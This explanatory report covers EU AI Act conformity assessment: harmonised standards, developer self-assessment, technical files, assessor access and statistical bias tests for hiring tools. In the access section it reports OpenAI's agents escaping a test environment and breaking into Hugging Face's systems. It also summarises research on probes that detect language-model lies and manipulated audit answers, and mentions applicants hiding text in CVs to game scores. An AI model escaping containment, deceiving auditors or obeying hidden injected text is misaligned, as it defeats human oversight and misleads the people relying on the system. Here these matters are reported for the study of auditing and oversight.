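The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on bias. It lasts only while the standard remains cited. Following a standard is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance in another way if it can justify the method. The presumption applies only if the developer has actually followed the standard, and for most listed uses, including hiring, the developer judges this itself before release.

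### The one standard so far

EN 18286:2026 is the first of the requested standards to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

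EN 18286 sets requirements for a developer's quality management system and mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk AI to have one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls the standard one of the first building blocks in a larger set, which is a better description than its claim that "This standard changes everything".

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), released for comment in October 2025, would require a developer to identify the legal requirements for its systems, decide how to meet each one, and put named roles in charge. The developer would need procedures for design, testing, data and suppliers, and for deciding whether an update is a substantial modification. After release, it would have to monitor its systems and report serious incidents to the authorities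 within two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases.

The draft requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. Developers must therefore write down their thresholds before a test, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. But developers still choose the thresholds, so the maker of tool A could set a minimum recall of 70%, record 75% and satisfy this clause.

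Similarly, the draft says developers "should consider" consulting the people a system affects, which in the language of standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. However, an accompanying example calls it essential to consult workers when developing AI to recruit or manage them.

The standards that would deal with a system's actual properties are the ones still missing. The CEN-CENELEC draft lists the main ones and the articles of the Act they relate to:

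| Subject | Draft standard | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 (supports the dataset standard) |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |

The standard on conformity assessment was also in preparation, as were supporting standards on logging and on testing language and image systems. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the others take as long, they could be in force before the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, but developers would have little time to redesign systems that failed to meet them.

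The accuracy standard may also lack thresholds. It will probably explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave value judgements to developers and ultimately to enforcement agencies, because standards committees usually avoid hard moral questions and there is little scientific agreement on acceptable error rates. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but it is unclear whether anyone is developing them.

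### Why a certified company can sell a bad system

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in 2023, well before any of the European standards. A certificate against it covers a company's management arrangements, not its products, and the auditor checks records to see whether staff follow the company's procedures. (ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits.) If a company selling tool A followed its procedures, tested the tool, recorded that it misses a quarter of melanomas and decided that this was acceptable, the auditor would still find the records in order.

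A standard for a particular system would have to specify something about the system itself, such as a test it must pass or a feature it must have. A management-system certificate, by contrast, can cover dozens of products, including some the company had not yet designed when the auditor visited.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's, so it asked for a new standard. The European draft borrows heavily from ISO/IEC 42001, which would give companies certified under the international standard a head start. But the draft defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, so several of the borrowed clauses use different criteria.

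EN 18286 is better suited to the Act, but it has the same basic limitation. The draft requires the quality management system's documentation to be common to all the developer's systems and "not specific to a particular AI system"; evidence about each system goes in that system's technical file. A developer that follows EN 18286 perfectly has therefore shown that it has a sound way of producing evidence on accuracy or bias, but someone still has to review the evidence itself.

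Management standards are still useful. A test result for version 4 is weak evidence about version 7, and a company that updates its product every two weeks cannot commission a new outside test each time. Procedures for controlling changes and investigating complaints may be the only safeguard that operates between assessments. They work best alongside a standard for the system itself, which does not yet exist.

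### Private committees and questions of rights

A standard on bias could determine how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women before it counts as defective. Its unelected drafters would then be deciding a question about people's rights, which rarely happens with a standard for something like lift cables. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, took this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

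The group complained that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests on the committees.

The group's legal argument relied on two cases at the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the second, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that the Commission had refused to release to two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). That case was about access to the standards themselves, and the group argued that the drafting should be just as open.

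The European Commission replied in February 2026 that standard-setting is a private activity that works by consensus, and that it is under public control because the Commission writes the request, monitors the drafting and assesses the result before citing it. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The two organisations say that JTC 21 has had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

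These are reasonable answers to the charge that nobody supervises the committees, but they are weaker on who sits on them. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations in 2025, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. It is hard to see how officials can judge whether a committee is balanced without knowing who employs its members. The emergency measures of October 2025 do not help either, since they gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group and allowed the formal vote to be skipped. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, but she cannot force it to do so (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

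If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right, the committees will mostly decline to settle the questions of rights, though both sides tend to assume they will. The maker of the melanoma tool will then decide for itself how many missed cancers are acceptable, and record the decision in a technical file that the public has no right to read. That is less open than any committee, and publishing the experts' affiliations would not change it. The Commission could set limits itself through common specifications, which it would then have to defend in public. It would have to set them separately for each use, because the error rate that is tolerable in detecting melanoma may not be tolerable in screening job applications.

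## Self-assessment by the developer

A hiring tool that first goes on sale in the EU after 2 December 2027 will need a conformity assessment. Its developer will carry out the assessment and make every decision in it. Annex VI of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, describes the procedure, which is called internal control. The developer checks its quality management system, examines the technical file, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

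### The procedure in order

The developer starts with its quality management system, which must cover the 13 subjects listed in Article 17, including design control, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. The developer decides whether its procedures cover them all, and if it has followed EN 18286, it can rely on the presumption of conformity. Banks can mostly meet these requirements through the governance rules they already follow. The developer keeps the documents describing the quality management system as the record.

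Next, the developer examines the technical file against each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For a hiring tool, this would include checking where the past applications came from, how the developer tested them for bias, and whether a recruiter can overrule a score. Annex VI does not require a new test at this point, so reading an old test report can be enough. It also does not require the review to be done by someone who was not involved in the earlier work. In a very small company, the engineer who designed the bias test could also write the report on it and decide that the result is acceptable, which the rules for product certifiers would forbid.

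The developer then verifies that how it designed the system and how it will monitor it after release are consistent with the file. This check can expose a file that describes a bias test nobody ran, but not a gap in testing that the file reflects accurately. If the developer never tested the tool on applicants over 60, and the file lists only the tests it did run, the file is still consistent with the work. Before a first release, the developer can check only its plan for monitoring, because no monitoring has taken place.

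The developer must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Neither Annex VI nor the list of documents to keep mentions a report of the assessment itself, so a developer could comply without recording who examined the file or what doubts they had.

The declaration of conformity identifies the system and the developer, states that the system complies with the Act, and lists any harmonised standards used to support that claim. It includes the date and the signatory's name, function and signature. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law, even though customers decide what to put into the software. The developer assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration.

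Finally, the developer affixes the CE marking. For software, this can be a digital mark shown in the interface or reached through a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number follows the mark. A mark without a number therefore indicates self-assessment, though the public may not know this.

### What the technical file contains

Annex IV lists nine items for the technical file and divides the second into eight parts. The entries below, for version 4 of the hiring tool, are invented.

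| Required content | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. General description, including purpose, version and instructions | Ranks applicants for shop jobs; recruiters use it in a web browser |
| 2a. Development methods and outside components | Built on a licensed language model, then trained further on past applications |
| 2b. Design logic, assumptions and trade-offs | Predicts whether a recruiter would offer an interview; ignores postcodes to reduce bias, at a cost of one point of accuracy |
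| 2c. Architecture and computing resources | One component extracts skills and work history, a second ranks applicants; training took 40 hours on eight processors |
| 2d. Training data | 310,000 applications to six retailers, 2021–2025, labelled with the recruiters' decisions |
| 2e. Human oversight | Recruiters see the main reasons for a score and can reopen any rejected application |
| 2f. Planned changes | Retraining every quarter; release only if test results stay within stated limits |
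| 2g. Tests | Signed report, 3 September 2027: on 12,000 applications kept out of training, the tool recommended 31% of men and 27% of women |
| 2h. Cybersecurity | Filter for hidden text that applicants insert to raise their scores |
| 3. Capabilities, limitations and foreseeable harm | Less accurate for people with career breaks, so it may disadvantage carers |
| 4. Why the performance metrics are suitable | Reports the share of qualified applicants it rejects, because overall accuracy can hide them |
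| 5. Risk management | Bias against older applicants: high risk; head of product responsible; next review in January |
| 6. Changes during the system's life | Version 3.2 stopped using graduation years |
| 7. Standards applied | EN 18286 in full; the firm's own methods, described in an appendix, for everything else |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | Copy signed by the managing director |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Monthly comparison of recommendation rates for men and women at customers that supply the data |

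Items 2b and 4 of Annex IV to the EU AI Act are the most revealing, because they require the developer to put its value judgements in writing. Item 2g requires every test report to be dated and signed by a responsible person, which makes it riskier to fabricate a report later. But Annex IV only lists what the file must contain, so a complete file can still describe a system that breaks the law.

The Act makes one part of the examination easier. It presumes that a system meets the requirement to use data suited to its setting if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the place and circumstances of its intended use. This is sensible, but it nearly restates the requirement, and the developer is the first to judge whether its data qualify.

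Smaller firms may present all this in a simplified form. The 2024 Act already gave small businesses this option, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11*. The July 2026 amendment extended it to "small mid-caps", companies with roughly 250 to 749 employees according to the law firm CMS. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that companies outgrowing the small-business category still face similar administrative burdens. A firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form supplied by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. The firm must still provide every element of Annex IV, but can do so in less detail and with a simpler layout.

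The same amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simplified quality management system, which the Act had previously allowed only for the very smallest, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on which parts of the system these firms may simplify. The relief is understandable, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since thirty people can build a hiring tool that screens a million applicants.

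### A trial with an emotion recognition system

Since the duties have not begun, there is little evidence on how well developers assess themselves. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe an exercise fairly close to a developer's self-assessment. They worked on the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and the story on screen changes with the viewer's apparent emotion. The original was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

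They used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only reliability and fairness. It had rated some other dimensions as equally risky but ran out of time for them.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, which looks mediocre but usable. Tests then showed something that an earlier review, based mainly on documents, had missed. The model assigns a probability to each emotion and picks the highest, and that highest probability was typically only about 27%. The team also measured entropy, which shows how evenly the probabilities are spread:

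H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy across four emotions is highest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25%. The model's entropy was 1.38, so it was barely distinguishing between the emotions even when its answer was correct.

The team could not test fairness at first because the images had no information on sex, race or age. It used another program to estimate these and found that most of the faces were white and few were very young or old. It then added a third set of images, trained a much larger network, and made ten altered copies of each picture to simulate poor lighting, head coverings and similar conditions.

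| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in the chosen emotion | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | not measured | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not measured | 45.61% |

The exercise improved the software and the knowledge of its weaknesses, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the team tested the two versions on different images. The model's reported confidence also rose to 79%, while it was right 68% of the time. If the reported confidence is an average over all its answers, the improved model is overconfident, since a well-calibrated model would be right 79% of the time.

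Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions, although its accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower for people aged 70 and over than for younger people. The team did not fix this because it could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. That is defensible for an art installation, and the team disclosed the gap and wrote that other uses would require a solution first. But the same people chose which dimensions to examine, decided which gaps were acceptable and awarded the pass. A company selling a product could use the same reasoning and be less open about it.

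None of this amounted to legal conformity. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the AI Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. The exercise skipped four of the catalogue's dimensions and did not include the quality management system, the full technical file, the monitoring system or the declaration that the Act requires. There was a more basic obstacle too. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, so without harmonised standards or common specifications to follow, the team would have needed a notified body however good its own work was. (In workplaces and schools the Act bans emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons.)

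### Arguments for and against

The best argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows the system. It knows where the data came from, which tests failed and which shortcuts the engineers took, while an outsider might need months to find out. The developer can also act on what it learns. When Autischer and colleagues first assessed the original software, they could not change it and could only list its failures. Once they controlled the code, the failures led to repairs. They also found that documents written during development captured the system's actual properties.

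Self-assessment is faster and cheaper than assessment by a notified body. The developer can begin an internal review on the day the tests finish, whereas a notified body has to receive an application, study the file and perhaps ask for more tests. The developer also avoids the assessor's fee, but still pays for the file, the tests and the quality management system.

Another argument for self-assessment, that it leaves legal responsibility with the company that can fix the system, applies equally to assessment by a notified body. The developer signs the same declaration under its "sole responsibility" either way. At most, a developer that assessed itself has no outsider's certificate to point to when something goes wrong.

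However, the person who examines the file works for a company that loses sales if the system fails the assessment. Even an honest manager may find a borderline result acceptable when the launch is three weeks away, and a requirement as loose as "appropriate" accuracy leaves much to the manager's judgment.

Developers also tend to test only for failures they have already thought of. A firm that has never considered career breaks will not check how its hiring tool treats people who have had one, and will leave this out of its file. An outside assessor can also miss problems, but is less likely to miss the same ones.

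The file is also imperfect evidence because the developer writes it knowing that the assessment depends on it. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to match the wording of the law and to describe weak results in general terms. Comparing the file with the actual design process gives some protection, but only if whoever does it looks beyond the documents.

These objections are most serious where failures are hard to see. If a lift manufacturer misjudges its own product, there may be an accident, and investigators will look for the cause. People wrongly rejected by a hiring tool seldom find out, so the developer may never hear from them. Yet the EU relies on self-assessment mainly for uses like hiring.

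### What would make a self-assessment credible

A developer has more reason to assess itself honestly if it expects someone to check the result later and expects consequences if the result is false. A signature that creates liability, lasting records, random inspections and penalties for false declarations would all help. The EU largely has the first two. It also has penalties, but no specific offence of making a false declaration, and it does not require random inspections.

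The signature commits the company and identifies the person who signed, but the Act itself sets no personal penalty for signing a false declaration. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and could add one.

The ten-year rule for documents is fairly strong, and member states must arrange for them to stay available if the developer goes bankrupt. The rule for logs, the automatic records of what the system did, is much weaker. A developer must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, which may be as short as six months. A rejected applicant who begins to suspect bias a year later may find that the log of their case no longer exists, even though the documents describing how the tool should work are still available.

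Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and the data behind it. If they have sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must evaluate it, and if it breaks the rules, they can order the developer to correct it within at most 15 working days. Anyone can lodge a complaint. EU law also protects employees who report a breach, which may be an important safeguard because an engineer may know that a test in the file never took place, while an inspector would struggle to find out. But the Act does not require authorities to inspect self-assessed systems at random, or to inspect a minimum share of them. Most investigations will probably follow complaints or incidents, and a biased hiring tool may lead to few of either.

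The Act has no separate fine for a false declaration. An authority would fine the developer for the underlying breach, taking into account whether it was intentional, and could also fine it for giving misleading answers to official questions. How much these fines deter developers depends on the chance of detection. If a firm can save €200,000 by skipping a proper bias test, a €2 million fine outweighs the saving only if the firm thinks its chance of being caught is above 10%.

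Random inspections would also help the Commission decide whether to use its power to require outside assessment for hiring tools and other listed uses. When using that power, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm. Investigations that start from complaints are a poor guide to this, because they concentrate on systems that already look suspicious. If authorities picked 100 self-assessed systems at random and found that 20 did not meet the requirements, they could estimate that about 13% to 29% of all self-assessed systems fell short.

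## The access and tests an assessor needs

An assessor will find different faults depending on whether the developer provides the technical file, a login to the system or the model itself. This applies to inspectors, to notified bodies before release and to auditors afterwards. If a law requires an assessment but does not mention access, as in the Australian draft, much of the result depends on what the developer is willing to provide.

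### What each kind of access reveals

Most research on assessors' access borrows its terms from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define "black-box" access as the ability to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. "White-box" access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. "Grey-box" access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities behind an answer. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and deploys the system, such as its code, data and internal test results.

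For a hiring tool, the main kinds of access compare roughly as follows.

| Access | What an assessor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The purpose, data sources, tests and weaknesses that the developer wrote down | Whether the documents are accurate; tests nobody thought of |
| Queries to the system | How the tool scores CVs that the assessor chooses | Why it gives those scores; failures on inputs nobody tried |
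| Logs and data | How the tool treated real applicants; gaps in the training data | Anything the developer or employer did not record |
| Model weights | What information the model picks up; faults that ordinary inputs rarely trigger | How employers use the scores |
| Staff interviews | Why engineers made a choice; whether they follow the written procedures | What the staff do not know or will not admit |

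An assessor should arguably be able to query the system at a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this minimum because outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever its design, and because an assessor can try new cases instead of relying on past ones. For example, an assessor can submit the same CV to a hiring tool under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. The early review of the RIOT emotion recognition software showed that documents are a poor substitute for queries.

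Nobody can try every input, so queries are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries might turn up examples, but failing to find any proves little. An assessor who can see the model's internal activity could train a small program to predict the user's politics from it. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably does not encode the user's politics and so cannot be adjusting to them. This test works less well for a CV screener, which will very likely encode an applicant's sex, perhaps from a name or a women's football club. Finding that information in the model would not show that the applicant's score depends on it.

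An assessor with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model. This short round of further training can bring back harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove, which matters more for general-purpose models than for hiring tools.

Assessors can use interviews and site visits to learn what the files leave out, but they may still see little once there. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. This was the only external investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

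Even with generous access to the developer, an assessor can miss some of a system's behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

### What EU law lets a notified body see

Annex VII of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, sets out what a notified body can demand. The notified body starts with the technical file. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires and, if appropriate, through a remote connection. It can require the developer to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

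Under Annex VII, a notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and found them insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request, and its access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. Annex VII does not specify who decides whether the other means were exhausted, so a reluctant developer can argue that they were not.

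The notified body may also enter the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems. It must periodically audit the quality management system and can retest certified systems during those audits. Annex VII does not mention staff interviews, but the developer must share "all necessary information", which could reasonably include answers from its engineers.

These rights are fairly strong, but they apply only when a notified body takes part. The developer of a CV screener assesses its own product, so no outsider has these rights before release.

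### How much access changes the findings

Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors gain from more access to a model, more queries and more computing power, varying the three separately and together. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small models. When the probe was reasonably large, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which are already visible.

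The second task was to catch a developer who cheated by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on how well they separated honest from manipulated answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probes scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the probes' result to roughly 0.7 on average.

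The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. On the same scale, 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave 0.90, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts with that layer gave 0.98. But when the probes were tested on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. An assessor usually doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

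The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, far fewer than a commercial hiring tool, so the exact figures will not apply to such tools. The general pattern is still relevant to Annex VII, which gives a notified body data first and the model last. That order is sensible for measuring bias but poor for catching a developer who manipulates the answers, because the notified body may see nothing suspicious enough to justify asking for the model.

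### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have reasons to limit access. A competitor could learn how a model works, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, since people have used them to imitate models and to extract training data.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce these risks. A developer can let assessors run their tools on the model through a remote interface that prevents them from copying it. Or assessors can build their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer can then run those tests on the real one. For unrestricted access, assessors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules can include penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. The remote interface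 is the least mature of these methods, and making one both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

Other industries have largely settled the argument over trade secrets in favour of giving auditors access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, notes that IT auditors have full access to material on a company's operations, and that regulators have similar access under a shared audit programme for medical devices. It would be hard to justify protecting the secrets of a company that sells CV screeners more than those of a company that makes pacemakers. Nearly three-quarters of the AI audits in the review were internal, and the review links this to outsiders' lack of access.

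Privacy is a harder problem because the records belong to people who never agreed to an audit, and measuring bias requires sensitive details such as their race. Developers often respond by removing or disguising data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects an auditor's conclusions. They trained one model to predict reoffending and another to predict health insurance coverage, measured racial disparities in each, and repeated the audits with poorer data.

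Small samples misled the simulated auditors. In the reoffending case, where the true difference between the groups was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 people pointed to bias against the wrong group. Leaving out a single important input could also hide a disparity if the auditors had to run the model on the incomplete data.

Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, did worst. Every synthetic-data method Zaccour and colleagues tried understated the disparities, and one made the groups appear to fare equally whether or not the model was strongly biased. Tables of right and wrong predictions for each group worked much better, with a little random noise added so that nobody could identify an individual. With more than 5,000 people, they were usually reliable even under strong privacy protection.

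A developer who offers synthetic records to protect privacy may be giving the assessor less useful evidence than a simple table of counts. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts when it examined a tax authority algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But counts cannot show where a disparity comes from, so Zaccour and colleagues want them to supplement access to individual records rather than replace it.

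### A bias test with numbers

Suppose an assessor runs a hiring tool on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it selects 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's:

0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

Another 2,000 applicants would give a slightly different ratio. To estimate how different, the assessor calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, where the tool selects a of m women and b of n men:

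SE = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Here that is √(1/240 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000), or about 0.074. The 95% interval is then:

0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.074) ≈ 0.69 to 0.93

The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere in that range. With 200 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval is much wider.

| People in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
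|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.11 |

The smaller test's result could have come from a tool that selects women at little more than half the men's rate, or from one that slightly favours women.

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, and New York City's bias-audit law relies on the same ratio. The tool in this example just passes, although 60 more women would have got through at the men's rate. The result also does not show that the true ratio is at least 0.80. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, about half of such tests would come out below it.

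Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply a stricter version of the US test, in which a ratio below 0.80 counts only if the difference is also statistically significant. This requires z to be at least 1.96 in the following formula, where p is the selection rate for both groups together:

z = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n))

In the larger test, z is about 3.0, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tool still passes because its ratio is not below 0.80. In the smaller test, the tool could select only 45 women, a ratio of 0.75, and still pass because z would be 1.7, too low to be statistically significant. A developer who wants to pass this version therefore has a reason to test few people.

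A rule that ignores significance has the opposite weakness. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on 24 invented candidate profiles, warns that small samples easily trigger the four-fifths rule. An assessor could instead require the whole interval to lie above 0.80. The tool would then have to select at least 276 of the 1,000 women in the larger sample, or 65 of the 200 in the smaller one, where it selected only 60 men. At a minimum, a report should give the sample sizes and the margin of error, as the audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) require.

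None of these calculations explains the gap. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that a disparity may come from the algorithm or from real differences between the groups of applicants. An assessor can help separate the two by submitting matched CVs that differ only in the name, but this requires access to query the tool.

The assessor also has to decide which applications to pool. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Overall, its algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the applications in this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

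When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines require, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants. That figure allows for false alarms from making hundreds of comparisons. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true share could be higher or lower. The researchers could find the problem only because they had individual records, since the company's overall figures did not reveal it.

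### Showing that a failure is rare

Some failures matter even if they happen very seldom. Suppose a hiring tool occasionally attaches one applicant's work history to another applicant's name. If it does this in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test can reasonably leave open:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

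By the statistical rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would still allow the tool up to 100 failures in a million applications, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, checking 30,000 trials takes 2,500 hours.

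The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If an assessor reformats each of 300 CVs in 100 ways, the 30,000 results may provide little more evidence than 300 trials.

The rule also offers no protection against people who deliberately look for failures, such as applicants who hide text in a CV to raise their score. Random trials will rarely include the one phrase that works. White-box access helps because an assessor can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use the results to guide the search. Casper and colleagues conclude that this finds weaknesses more efficiently than queries alone, though the best attacks on language models sometimes come from people using trial and error.

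### Which duties a test can check

Many duties under the AI Act do not translate into a measurement. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (December 2025) grouped the duties under 11 headings, seven from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines and four for quality management, risk management, documentation and records. They divided these into 48 narrower requirements and found 66 ways to verify them, drawing on international standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and scientific papers.

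Buscemi and colleagues labelled each of 66 methods as a control, which checks a procedure, document or safeguard, or as a test, which measures how the system behaves. They also recorded whether each method applies to the data, the model, the developer's processes or the final product. Only 13 of the 66 are tests.

Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes out as the most testable duty. An assessor can overload the system, attack it, make parts of it fail, or check how it performs when the incoming data change. Calibration, the match between a system's confidence and its results, is harder to test in a hiring tool, because the employer may interview only the people the tool recommends, so nobody learns whether its low scores were right.

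At the other extreme, all seven methods for human oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time. Finding out whether operators use this override well would take a test, such as planting wrongly rejected applications to see whether operators catch them.

Buscemi and colleagues tried the scheme on software that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The developers had tested the software under heavy simulated traffic and against artificial attacks, but several other entries describe only what they should do or plan to do. The scheme is useful as a checklist of evidence to ask for, but it sets no pass marks.

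### What tests before release miss

A test before release usually measures what the tool recommends, but the outcome for an applicant also depends on what a recruiter does with the recommendation. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so the researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. In earlier research they cite, which involved fewer applications, recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. The same tool may therefore advise recruiters at a small firm and effectively make the decision at a large one, where overseers are more likely to defer to it, even though the developer's tests would give the same results in both cases.

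The deployer's applicants may also differ from the people in the test, and may change over time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later the lender retrains it or starts serving a different mix of regions. Overall accuracy stays the same, so the lender's usual monitoring detects no problem. But the gap between groups has grown past the limit that would have blocked the launch.

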